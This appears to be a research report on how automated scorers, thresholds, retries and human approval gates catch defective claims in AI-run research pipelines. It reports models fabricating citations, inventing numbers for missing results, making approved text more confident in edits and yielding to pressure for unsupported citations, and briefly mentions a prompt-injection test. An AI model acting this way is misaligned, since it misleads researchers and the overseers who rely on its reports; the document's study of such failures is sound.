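The models' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when a paper no longer needed human review, which is a problem for a pipeline with a stop boundary. If the scores were well calibrated, about 96 of every 100 findings with a confidence of 0.96 would be correct.

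Even with these limits, a pass from a scorer that finds nearly every known error is much stronger evidence than a pass from one that misses two-thirds of them. Scorers have improved, so the errors they missed in 2025 may be a poor guide to what the best ones miss now, at least for the kinds of errors CRED covers.

### Harder judgments

Repeating an experiment is a stronger test than reading about it, but agents often can't do it. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and fixed in advance what would count as reproducing it and how much computing the agent could use. Four agents tried to reproduce each result once.

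| What the papers' authors had released | Share reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| No trained model, so the agent had to train one | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing budget, so the agents usually stopped long before they ran out. A failed attempt is weak evidence against the paper, because the agent may have been unable to do the work. If a scorer passed only reproduced results, people would have to judge most of these papers.

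Other judgments have no result to reproduce. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs for which they reported strong confidence in their judgments. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time.

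Guessing would score 50% on average and, with 92 pairs, between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the model's result is hard to distinguish from luck. It can't be compared directly with the 99% from CRED, which measures the share of known errors a model finds. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' opinions, which could be wrong. Still, being good at finding errors does not seem to make a model good at judging which research is worth doing.

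The verdict can also depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. Under a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the share of sound proposals the model recognised as sound fell from 100% to 74.4%. Newer models may do better, but with this one, rewording the prompt greatly changed how many of the same proposals passed.

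### Integrity filtering and epistemic filtering

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that developers of AI review tools often confuse two tasks. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, meaning that the reported results follow from the data and code, the citations exist, and the text is not plagiarised. A paper that fails has a definite problem, but one that passes may still be bad science. Epistemic filtering judges how credible or valuable the science is, using signals that a machine can detect. Hullman writes about peer review, but a claim score in a research pipeline can mix the two tasks in the same way.

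She objects that researchers still dispute what the epistemic signals mean. Even replication (repeating a study on new data), which seems the safest of these signals, can mislead. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small or too noisy to show it. Leakage of test data into the training data can also make a false improvement replicate every time.

Another signal is robustness, or how often a result holds when researchers repeat an analysis under many reasonable choices of method. A reviewer would be wrong to conclude that a result that holds in 80% of the versions has an 80% chance of being true, because someone chose the versions rather than sampling them at random, and all of them may share the same flaw in the data.

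Some developers also want to reward preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. This helps readers separate predictions from explanations that came later. Hullman worries that requiring it would penalise exploratory work, which has produced much of the progress in machine learning. She adds that using the same data twice does not invalidate a result if the statistics account for it.

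Hullman also shows that the value of a piece of information depends on the question. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, she calculated how much a reviewer would gain from knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated. Both facts helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to their noise, but neither helped to identify results that had the direction of the effect right.

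The usual safeguard is to let human reviewers decide how much weight each signal deserves, but Hullman doubts that this is enough. If a tool's developers cannot explain what a signal means, the average reviewer is unlikely to work it out. People also tend to rely on what a system shows them when they lack the time or expertise to check it.

The main reply to Hullman is that some filter is necessary. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now scarce, because papers and even reviews are much quicker to produce than to verify. A journal that had too many papers to read and used no automatic signals would still have to choose which to read, perhaps by order of arrival or the authors' reputation, and neither is obviously better than a flawed score.

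Hullman accepts much of this and does not call for a ban on AI in review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores but at 0.49 with one another. A second AI reviewer may therefore be a less independent check than it appears. Hullman and Baumann et al. both warn that authors can raise an automated score without improving the science.

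The shortage of reviewers is a good reason to use scores to decide what people read first. But it does not make the scores more accurate, so it is a weaker reason to rely on them to decide whether a conclusion is true.

Hullman proposes that developers state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, what assumptions connect the two, when it fails and how a reviewer might misread it. For AutoResearchClaw's numeric check, the signal is a match between a reported number and the registry, which indicates that the pipeline measured that value. A missing match is a good reason to stop a draft. The known failures would include T10, where every value was real but the experiment could not answer its question. A reviewer who had read that entry would know to compare the conditions before trusting the pass.

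## Choosing the threshold

A team that knows what its scorer can detect still has to decide how high a claim must score to pass. A higher threshold catches more defects but sends reviewers more sound claims. How well a threshold works also depends on the rest of the pipeline, including how many defects it produces and whether it can rewrite claims that fail.

### Defects among the passed claims

The share of passed claims that are defective depends on the scorer's recall, *r*, and two other rates. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all claims that are defective, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound claims that the scorer flags. Dividing the defective claims that pass by all the claims that pass gives

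share of passed claims that are defective = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims contains 200 defective ones. A scorer with 85% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 170 of the defective claims and 40 of the sound ones, 210 in all. Of the 790 that pass, 30 (3.8%) are defective.

Even a low defect rate among passed claims matters, because a paper contains many claims. If 3.8% of passed claims were defective and defects were independent, a paper with 50 passed claims would have only about a 14% chance of containing no defects (0.962⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14).

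Defects often share a cause. For example, one faulty experiment gave AutoResearchClaw eight false zeros. If the 50 claims formed ten groups of five, each either entirely right or entirely wrong, then 0.962¹⁰ ≈ 68% of papers would be free of defects. The average would still be 1.9 defects per paper, so papers with any defects would average about six instead of two. A reviewer who finds one defect therefore has good reason to check the other claims that rest on the same data or code.

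Moving the stop boundary changes recall and false alarms together. The table shows two more invented settings for the same batch. Its last column assumes that defects are independent.

| Stop boundary | Recall | False-alarm rate | Claims flagged | Defects among passed claims | Papers with 50 passed claims and no defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 2% | 156 | 60 of 844 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 5% | 210 | 30 of 790 | 14% |
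| 0.90 | 95% | 20% | 350 | 10 of 650 | 46% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 gives reviewers 54 more claims to read and exposes 30 more defects. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds another 140 claims and exposes 20 more defects, or seven extra readings per defect. The second increase is worthwhile only if keeping one defect out of the finished paper is worth more than the effort of seven readings.

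The same setting also gives different results in pipelines with different shares of defective claims. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were defective, the scorer with 85% recall would pass 3 of them, but 49 of its 66 flags would be false alarms. If 500 were defective, 14% of the passed claims would be wrong. Real pipelines differ even more than this, as FabScore's results for FARS and MLR-Agent show.

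### When a scorer does more harm than good

Reviewers can still catch defects that the scorer passes, but automation bias may lower their catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of defects when they read claims without scores but only 30% in claims marked as passed, and that they remove every defect the scorer flags.

Without a scorer, 80 of the 200 defects escape. The scorer with 85% recall passes 30 defects, and reviewers miss 70% of those, so 21 escape. A scorer with 30% recall passes 140 defects, and at the same miss rate 98 escape, which is 18 more than with no scorer.

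Let *u* be the reviewers' catch rate without scores and *c* their catch rate on passed claims. The scorer helps if (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) is less than 1 − *u*, which gives

break-even recall = 1 − (1 − *u*)/(1 − *c*) = 1 − (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the score had no effect on reviewers, a scorer with any recall above zero would help. If reviewers read only the flagged claims, the scorer's recall would have to exceed 60%, the share of defects reviewers catch without scores. If reviewers wrongly approve 10% of flagged defects, the break-even recall rises from 43% to 50%.

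The first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%, below all these figures except zero, while the best current scorers are well above them on known errors. But the catch rates are invented, and the formula assumes that passed defects are no harder to spot than the rest. If the passed defects are subtler, reviewers would have missed many of them anyway, so the break-even recall is lower. The comparison also assumes that a team without a scorer would have time to read all 1,000 claims.

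### Retries

A pipeline that rewrites a failed claim gives a defect another chance to pass. Suppose the pipeline cannot get a claim right, and each defective draft has a 15% chance of passing. Over five independent tries, the chance that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%. The scorer still has a recall of 85% on single drafts, but it stops only 44% of such claims, barely more than the break-even 43%.

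Usually some drafts are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for systems that draw several answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. Let *a* be the chance that a draft is both sound and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. With *N* drafts, the chance of submitting a sound answer is

(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one draft passes, and it approaches 1 as the number of tries grows. The other part, *a*/*s*, is the share of passing drafts that are sound, and more tries do not improve it.

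If the pipeline gets a hard claim right in 10% of its drafts and the scorer is the same as before, *a* is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and *s* is 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.23. The last column shows the results if the pipeline needs two passes in a row.

| Outcome | One try | Up to five tries | Up to five tries, two passes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound draft gets through | 9.5% | 30% | 7% |
| A defective draft gets through | 13.5% | 43% | 10% |
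| The pipeline halts | 77% | 27% | 83% |

Retries cut the halt rate from 77% to 27%, so a person sees far fewer of these hard claims, even though most of the drafts that get through are defective.

A pipeline with more attempts therefore needs a stricter cut-off. Iyengar found this with coding agents that fix software issues. When the agent had one attempt per issue, a cut-off of 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes. Iyengar's planning method used no cut-off for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. A research pipeline can be stricter than that on the first attempt if a rejected claim goes to a person.

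### Consecutive passes in NVAITC AI Scientist

NVIDIA and a hospital in Taiwan built a research system with a retry loop of this kind. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NVAITC AI Scientist*, describe the loop as part of a service that reviews research proposals. It checks whole outputs, such as a summary of a proposal, rather than single claims:

1. A language model writes the output.
2. An evaluator model judges whether the output is sufficient and states its confidence.
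3. If the output is sufficient and the confidence meets a threshold, the loop adds one to its count of consecutive passes. Otherwise it resets the count to zero and saves the evaluator's criticisms for the next attempt.
4. The loop returns to step 1 until it has enough consecutive passes or runs out of retries.

The model writes a new output on every attempt, even after a pass, so two consecutive passes mean that two different drafts each passed once. The evaluator has judged the final draft only once.

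Requiring two passes in a row still stops many defects. If every draft is defective and has a 15% chance of passing, the chance of two passes in a row within five tries is about 8%, compared with 56% for a single pass. But the requirement does not make the final draft of a given claim any more reliable. In the hard-claim example, 59% of the drafts that get through are defective whether the loop requires one pass or two. The extra pass mainly blocks work whose drafts seldom pass. Getting more evidence about the final draft would require evaluating it again unchanged.

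These calculations treat drafts as independent, but the writing model gets feedback after each failed draft. That feedback may help it fix real problems or steer it towards whatever the evaluator accepts. Over 18 runs, the evaluators flagged 852 deficiencies. The stage that rewrites the proposal averaged 9.5 attempts and never passed on the first try.

Huang and colleagues do not report the confidence threshold or how many consecutive passes the loop required. A single pass was apparently enough at the proposal review stage, which averaged 1.7 attempts, so some runs must have ended after one.

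### Second opinions from similar scorers

Scoring an unchanged draft again helps only if the scorer's mistakes vary from one run to the next. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly from generating new answers, and warns that repeated agreement from a model judge does not show that the judge is reliable.

Iyengar tested repeated checks using published verdicts from eight model judges. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single such verdict slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. A team would have to test its own scorer on its own claims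 to know which result to expect.

The same problem limits a second scorer. Suppose the team runs a second scorer on the invented batch, also with a recall of 85%, and flags any claim that either scorer flags. If their misses were independent, only 15% × 15% of the 200 defects, or about 4.5, would pass both. But suppose neither scorer can detect 24 of the 30 defects the first one missed, such as contaminated test data when both read only the paper. The second scorer can then catch at most six more defects. It also raises the number of false alarms from 40 to 78 if the two scorers' false alarms are independent.

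Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*,

effective number of independent votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

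The nine judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli also got about two effective votes on a task with definite answers. A second scorer would still have some value at a correlation of 0.39. In the invented batch, about 14 defects would pass both scorers, which is roughly half as many as would pass a single scorer but three times as many as would pass both if their misses were independent.

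Using models from different developers may help a little. In Kohli's study, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a larger gap, with 0.53 for the same developer and 0.34 for different ones. Its panel was worth about 2.6 votes and beat every individual judge. In Kohli's study, the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

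*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same weakness in a pipeline for economic theory, where one model tries to refute the arguments that another proposes. If both models accept the same flawed lemma, the error goes undetected. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to find it. Ding and colleagues recommend an executable test, a measurement on held-out data or review by a person with access to the facts.

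### Fixed cut-offs and middle bands

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off such as 0.80. Using one assumes that a score of 0.80 means the same thing for every kind of claim and still does when the pipeline changes.

That assumption can fail when a team upgrades the model that writes the claims, because a stronger model's mistakes, though fewer, are harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems that have both basic and more thorough tests. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

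A fixed threshold can pass a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's. If the scorer gives a number, the team can correct for this by adjusting the threshold for each model. When Iyengar applied a fixed threshold to mathematics answers from two Llama models, 16 of 19 scorers passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When the threshold was reset for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, about what would be expected by chance.

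With two cut-offs, claims above the upper one pass, claims below the lower one go back to the pipeline for rewriting, and people decide the middle band. This saves reviewers from reading the clearest cases, but it assumes that the scorer's mistakes fall mostly in the middle. The eight zeros from AutoResearchClaw matched their records exactly, so a score based on that match would have given them top scores. Rewritten claims also get another chance to pass.

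*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a similar arrangement in which a cheap model judge decides the cases it is confident about and a stronger model, instead of a person, decides the rest. When the two disagreed, people sided with the stronger model on 57 of 69 items and with the cheap judge on one. But on prose with no reference answer, every model judge was close to chance and still confident, so a person who reviewed only the middle band of scores would see few of those mistakes.

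### Thresholds calibrated on labelled data

A team can also calculate its threshold from claims that people have already checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a guarantee about new cases. Applied to research papers, it would work like this:

1. People label every claim in *n* papers as true or false.
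2. For each paper, the team finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning that no false claim passes at that threshold or any higher one.
3. The team sorts these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the risk it will accept.

With 99 papers and a risk of 10%, the team would pick the 90th-lowest threshold. The next paper's own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold, and if so, none of the paper's passed claims is false. The guarantee covers the whole paper, so it holds even if defects cluster. In the earlier example, only 14% of papers were free of defects.

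Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on short biographies written by GPT-4. The share with no false claims rose from 30% to 80%, and the filter kept most of the original claims.

The method assumes that the labelled papers and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the method could do much better than 90% in one field and much worse in another.

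Several experiments on other tasks show what happens when the new cases are different:

- *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% risk on arithmetic problems. On a different set of mathematics problems, the actual risk was 14.8%.
- *ConformalGuard* (2026) set a limit of 1% on false alarms using one collection of legitimate emails and got 2.1% on another. Its guarantee covers only false alarms, so it says nothing about recall.
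- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and applied the threshold to claims from other models. Accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored the accuracy, but the filter then left many more answers with no claims at all.

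A team would therefore need to recalibrate after changing the writing model, the scorer, the subject or the instructions to the people who label claims. Retries can also break the assumption. If the labelled claims were all first drafts but the pipeline rewrites claims until they pass, the labelled claims are no longer like the ones the pipeline accepts. Ding and colleagues warn that long research pipelines routinely violate the assumptions behind such guarantees.

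Calibration can also set the edge of a middle band of uncertain verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) limit the share of wrong verdicts among the cases a model judge decides itself. If the judge's confidence about an answer to a factual question is too low, it searches the web and judges the answer again. If its confidence is still too low, it sets the answer aside for human review, but no people took part in the study.

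Strict limits require a lot of labelled data. Even if the judge makes no mistakes during calibration, it takes 59 accepted verdicts to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299.

Strict limits also leave most cases for people to review. With a limit of 5%, the four judges in Badshah and colleagues' study settled 3% to 21% of one model's answers to trivia questions, and at most 2% of its answers to questions that combine several facts. With a limit of 20%, they settled 91% to 100% of the trivia answers and 14% to 86% of the multi-fact answers. The judges were small models, and a better judge would settle more cases at the same limit. More evidence also helped. On another set of questions, web search raised the share of answers that one judge could settle at the 20% limit from 7% to 82%.

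## What the human reviewer sees and decides

The threshold determines which claims reach a person. How much that person can do about a claim depends on the evidence the pipeline supplies and whether it waits for their answer. Paper Pilot, the manuscript-writing system with gates that only a person can open, has unusually detailed rules for both.

### Paper Pilot's eight gates

Jha and colleagues give every decision to the manuscript owner, the person accountable for the paper. The owner approves one part of the work at each gate, and certain problems block progress until the owner resolves them.

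| Gate | What the owner approves | What blocks progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Topic, field and target journal | An undefined journal or an unclear field |
| Literature | The sources the paper may cite | Missing publication details or an unsupported source |
| Method | The description of the method | An unverified detail or unclear human authority |
| Evidence | The evidence behind the claims | Missing data, an untraceable figure or an unsupported number |
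| Claim | Each scientific claim | A fabricated result, an exaggeration or an unmarked inference |
| Reviewer override | The response to model reviewers | Conflicting or unsupported recommendations |
| Section | Each finished section | An unresolved placeholder or a citation gap |
| Final release | The whole manuscript | An unapproved section or incomplete references |

Paper Pilot drafts one section at a time. The owner can approve a section, approve it with minor edits, send it back or reject it, and a log records the decision.

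Model reviewers can point out gaps and recommend changes, but only the owner may decide whether the science is valid, the methods are adequate, the evidence is sufficient and the paper is ready for release. Jha and colleagues argue that if one model writes a claim and another approves it, the paper looks reviewed even though no accountable person has judged it.

The owner must overrule a model reviewer when it contradicts the supplied evidence, misrepresents a source or approves an unsupported claim. The owner can catch that last error only by also checking the claims that the model approved.

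### One claim from draft to decision

Paper Pilot does not give claims a numeric score. Instead, a model gives each claim one of four labels:

- A grounded fact has direct support in the cited literature or the evidence the owner supplied.
- An inference follows from the evidence, but no source states it.
- An assumption is something the draft relies on that nobody has verified.
- A placeholder marks missing information.

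In the earlier image classifier example, the model would first split the draft into claims, and the owner would confirm that the list was complete. The model would then label each claim and link it to evidence. "Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.6%" is a grounded fact with a link to the experiment log. "The gain comes from the new training schedule" is an inference. With invented entries, part of its record might look like this:

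| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The gain comes from the new training schedule |
| Type | Interpretation |
| Label | Inference |
| Evidence | Experiment log, runs 14 and 22 |
| Run details | Code version, data hash and random seed for each run |
| Risk flag | Unverified |
| Approval status | Pending |
| Approver and time | Blank |
| Revision history | First draft |

A claim passes the claim gate only if it has a label, a link to evidence and the owner's approval. The owner opens the two runs, sees that they differ in batch size as well as schedule, and returns the claim. The pipeline can run an experiment that changes only the schedule, or it can weaken the claim to "The new schedule may have contributed to the gain", which the owner could then approve.

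The approval covers only that wording. If a later edit for style drops "may have", Paper Pilot's rules require a new evidence check and a new label.

The contaminated test data behind the accuracy claim is harder to catch. The data hash identifies the file each run used but does not show that the training and test images overlap. The owner would have to compare the two sets of images, and the label "grounded fact" gives little reason to do so. In Paper Pilot, therefore, the owner reviews all claims with the model's verdict in view.

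### What the Paper Pilot tests measured

Jha and colleagues tested the rules for drafting, without human reviewers. In the main test, two models wrote a related-work section on six topics using four real papers. The papers covered only four of the topics, but the prompt required a citation for each of the six.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations (25%). Seven pointed to papers that do not exist, and 27 gave a real paper's identifier with the wrong author or year. Under Paper Pilot's rules, neither model fabricated a citation. A program scored the drafts by looking up each identifier, so the result does not depend on a model judge.

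Two smaller tests used invented data. One asked the model for results the data did not contain, such as a p-value. The other asked it to make an approved paragraph "more polished and compelling" and counted edits that added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a cautious phrase.

| Measure | Model | Ordinary prompt | Paper Pilot's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 120 | 0 of 108 |
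| | GPT-5.2 | 34 of 135 | 0 of 60 |
| Unsupported topics marked as gaps | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Numbers invented for missing results | GPT-4o mini | 60 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Edits that strengthened the claims | GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

GPT-4o mini fabricated no citations even under the ordinary prompt, but only because it wrote about all 60 unsupported topics without citing anything, so a citation checker would have had nothing to flag.

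The rules work well for citations but much less well for edits. In more than half of the revisions, the models still made the text more confident than the owner had approved. An owner who does not reread edited sections would miss this.

Nobody has tested the human gates. Jha and colleagues did not measure how often owners catch a bad claim, how accurately the models label claims or how long approval takes. They wrote their own paper with Paper Pilot, but the published summary of the process contains little information about the quality of the review. Six of its nine entries list the gate outcome as "Drafted", and in one the owner's only recorded input is a command to continue. The full approval records are in a public repository.

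No software enforces the gates, either. Paper Pilot runs in an ordinary chat with a model such as ChatGPT or Claude and relies on the prompt and the owner's discipline. In a test by Jha and colleagues, after the model marked the unsupported topics as gaps, the user said that the journal's editor would not accept placeholders and demanded real citations. GPT-4o mini then supplied unsupported citations for 26 of 36 topics, and GPT-5.2 for 2 of 24. By contrast, a false instruction hidden in the supplied literature had no effect on either model.

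An owner in a hurry could apply the same pressure, and because the owner writes the prompts, a prompt is a weak safeguard. Jha and colleagues propose software that would check each claim's approval status and block unapproved text, but they have not built it.

### Brain Researcher's claim decisions

Researchers can defensibly analyse the same brain imaging data in many ways. When 70 teams analysed one dataset, no two used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents run such analyses under rules that a researcher sets in advance.

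Before an analysis starts, a commitment card can record the question, the permitted methods and the criteria for success and failure. The platform stores a digital fingerprint of the card, so anyone can detect a later change. In interactive use, a researcher must approve, modify or reject the plan before anything runs. In autonomous use, a software critic can make that decision without human approval.

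After the analysis, a review layer checks the files and logs. A BLOCK finding means a serious flaw, such as using test data to choose a model's features, and the claim cannot go forward until someone fixes the flaw. A WARN finding means a risk, such as a missing random seed, that another analysis or a caveat could resolve. The review layer then assigns one of six decisions.

| Decision | When it applies |
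|---|---|
| Accepted | The claim holds in most of the permitted analyses, no single reasonable choice reverses it, and it passes every required check |
| Qualified | The claim holds only under conditions that the record names |
| Revised | A check failed, the plan changed, and the new version passed the same rules |
| Blocked | Too little data, a design flaw or a similar limit prevents confirmation, however strong the result looks |
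| Rejected | The claim fails the relevant statistical or replication test |
| Deferred | The claim passes the internal checks but needs more, such as replication on other data |

If the rules cannot settle a question, the review layer can pause and escalate it to the researcher or a specialist. Software therefore makes most of the claim decisions in Brain Researcher, whereas Paper Pilot leaves them all to the owner. The researcher still interprets the results and writes the paper.

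A reviewer learns more from the six decisions than from a pass or a flag. One study compared how people in different cultures process social information and found an apparent difference in brain activity. Each group had only 6 to 8 entries in the analysis, well below the recommended 17, so the platform blocked the claim. A reviewer can see from "blocked" that the study needs more data, while "rejected" would have suggested that the idea was wrong.

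A reviewer who reads only a claim's status can miss problems listed elsewhere in the record. In a sample record from an earlier project, the claim that brain connectivity predicts a set of behavioural measures has the status "accepted", but the record lists a failed check further down. After adjustment for demographics and IQ, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour fell from 0.190 to 0.105, below the required 0.133. The record limits the claim's scope to reflect this and includes a warning that the status is not ground truth.

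### An error the automated review missed

In a study of schizophrenia, researchers expected patients and healthy people to differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. During the analysis a server failed, and a general-purpose coding agent took over. The agent counted every statistically significant result as support, including results in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so almost every version of the analysis seemed to support the hypothesis.

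The review layer did not flag the mistake. A human reviewer found it by inspecting the code, the outputs and a chart of the results across all versions. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. Support came from every comparison that used either of two connectivity measures and from none that used the other two. The claim ended up as qualified.

Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of results and a warning for when a general-purpose agent takes over. They also tested Brain Researcher's review layer on 60 prepared cases, and it accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. With so few invalid cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 19%. They assembled the cases after adding the direction check, so the test is weak evidence of how well the layer would catch kinds of mistakes nobody has seen yet.

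### What makes a gate effective

The reviewer in the schizophrenia study could open the code and knew which direction the hypothesis predicted. A reviewer who saw only the claim and its near-unanimous support would have had no reason to object.

A gate must therefore give the reviewer access to the evidence. Paper Pilot's records and Brain Researcher's stored files do this, whereas ScientistOne strips the evidence links from its final text. The reviewer must also be competent to judge the evidence. One paper may need a statistician for some claims and a laboratory scientist for others, and Jha and colleagues suggest that several approvers could share the owner's role. Brain Researcher meets the same need by escalating to a specialist.

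A reviewer reading the evidence might take ten minutes to compare two experiment runs, and a paper can contain dozens of claims. The time available for each claim therefore depends on where the pipeline places its gates and how much it sends to them.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and it helps if they have nothing to lose by refusing. Paper Pilot's owner has complete authority but also wants the paper published. A colleague with no stake in the paper would probably find it easier to refuse.

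Finally, a reviewer's refusal has to stop the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can record a rejection and carry on anyway, from an effective gate, where the reviewer's decision controls whether the next step can run. Jarmak writes about software development, but the distinction also applies to research pipelines. By this standard, Paper Pilot's gates are advisory in an ordinary chat window, because nothing prevents the owner from copying out an unapproved section. A team can test its own gate by deliberately rejecting a claim and checking whether the pipeline still finishes the paper.

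These conditions rest on reasoning and a few cases, not on experiments that varied them one at a time. Enforcement is the easiest condition to verify, because a single rejected claim can show that the gate doesn't stop the pipeline.

### When a check fails to run

Sometimes a scorer returns no verdict because a database is offline or a file is missing. The gate can then fail open, which lets the claim through, or fail shut, which holds the claim until the check runs or a person decides.

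In the earlier invented batch of 1,000 claims, 200 are defective, and the scorer flags 210 claims and passes 30 of the defective ones. Suppose the scorer crashes on 100 claims at random. If the gate fails open and passes those claims, 47 defective claims get through instead of 30. If it fails shut and sends them to reviewers, the reviewers have 289 claims to read instead of 210. Real crashes are unlikely to be random, because unusual files and long experiments are more likely to cause them, and claims that depend on these may also be more likely to be wrong.

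Brain Researcher blocks a prediction study before it starts if the file that separates training data from test data is missing. But if the review layer lacks a detail that one of its rules needs, the rule may issue a warning or not run. A claim is not automatically accepted because a detail is missing, but it can be decided with one fewer check.

A check can also run without proving anything. Jarmak distinguishes whether a check ran properly on the intended file from whether its judgment is any good. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, documents both problems in a research project where AI systems ran much of the pipeline and people made the rulings. One gate verified a different copy of a file from the one that later stages loaded, so its pass was not evidence about the file in use. Another check, meant to find corrupted lines, matched every line it read and reported three corrupted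 lines in a clean three-line file.

A failed check should also leave a record of why it failed. One program in Zhang's project used the same marker for a configuration error and for a number with no traceable source, so a reader could not tell whether to fix the settings or distrust the number. AutoResearchClaw's block on drafts has a similar weakness.

The project also has a good example of failing shut. An AI session was told to rerun a saved procedure, but no such procedure had ever existed. The session stopped and asked for a decision instead of reconstructing one from the written description.

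### The exception of August 11, 2026

A stopped pipeline puts pressure on whoever can restart it. Zhang's project recorded one such decision in detail.

Some training methods score each step an AI agent takes. To test whether these scores identify the steps that matter, the study's pipeline replayed agents' attempts at simulated household tasks and tried different actions at each step. The prompts for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a formatting error, so the pipeline had to replay that model's attempts from the beginning.

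The instructions for the new run allowed the analysis to begin only if at least 20 of 27 attempts were complete. The run reached its computing limit with 15 of 28 complete. Nobody was supervising the run at the time. The session did not start the analysis and asked the author for a decision.

The session's report gave two readings of the rule. If an attempt counted as complete only when every step had been replayed, 15 complete attempts were too few. But the study's analysis rules, fixed earlier, required only four complete steps per attempt, and according to the report, all 28 attempts would meet that standard. The run had also covered 88.3% of the steps, not far below the 92.1% in the original analysis. The report recommended going ahead with a clear label, but left the choice to the author because "stopping is always the correct unattended default".

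The author allowed the analysis the same day, on two main conditions. Every result had to carry a label saying coverage was partial, and the report had to show where the missing steps were. The affected claims in the paper stayed under review until a separate step cleared them later that day.

The record makes it possible to check this decision. It shows that the author ruled before the analysis ran, so the new results could not have influenced the ruling, although the author already knew the results from the faulty version. It also preserves two mistakes:

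- The analysis kept 26 attempts, not 28. That was still more than 20, so the ruling did not depend on the error.
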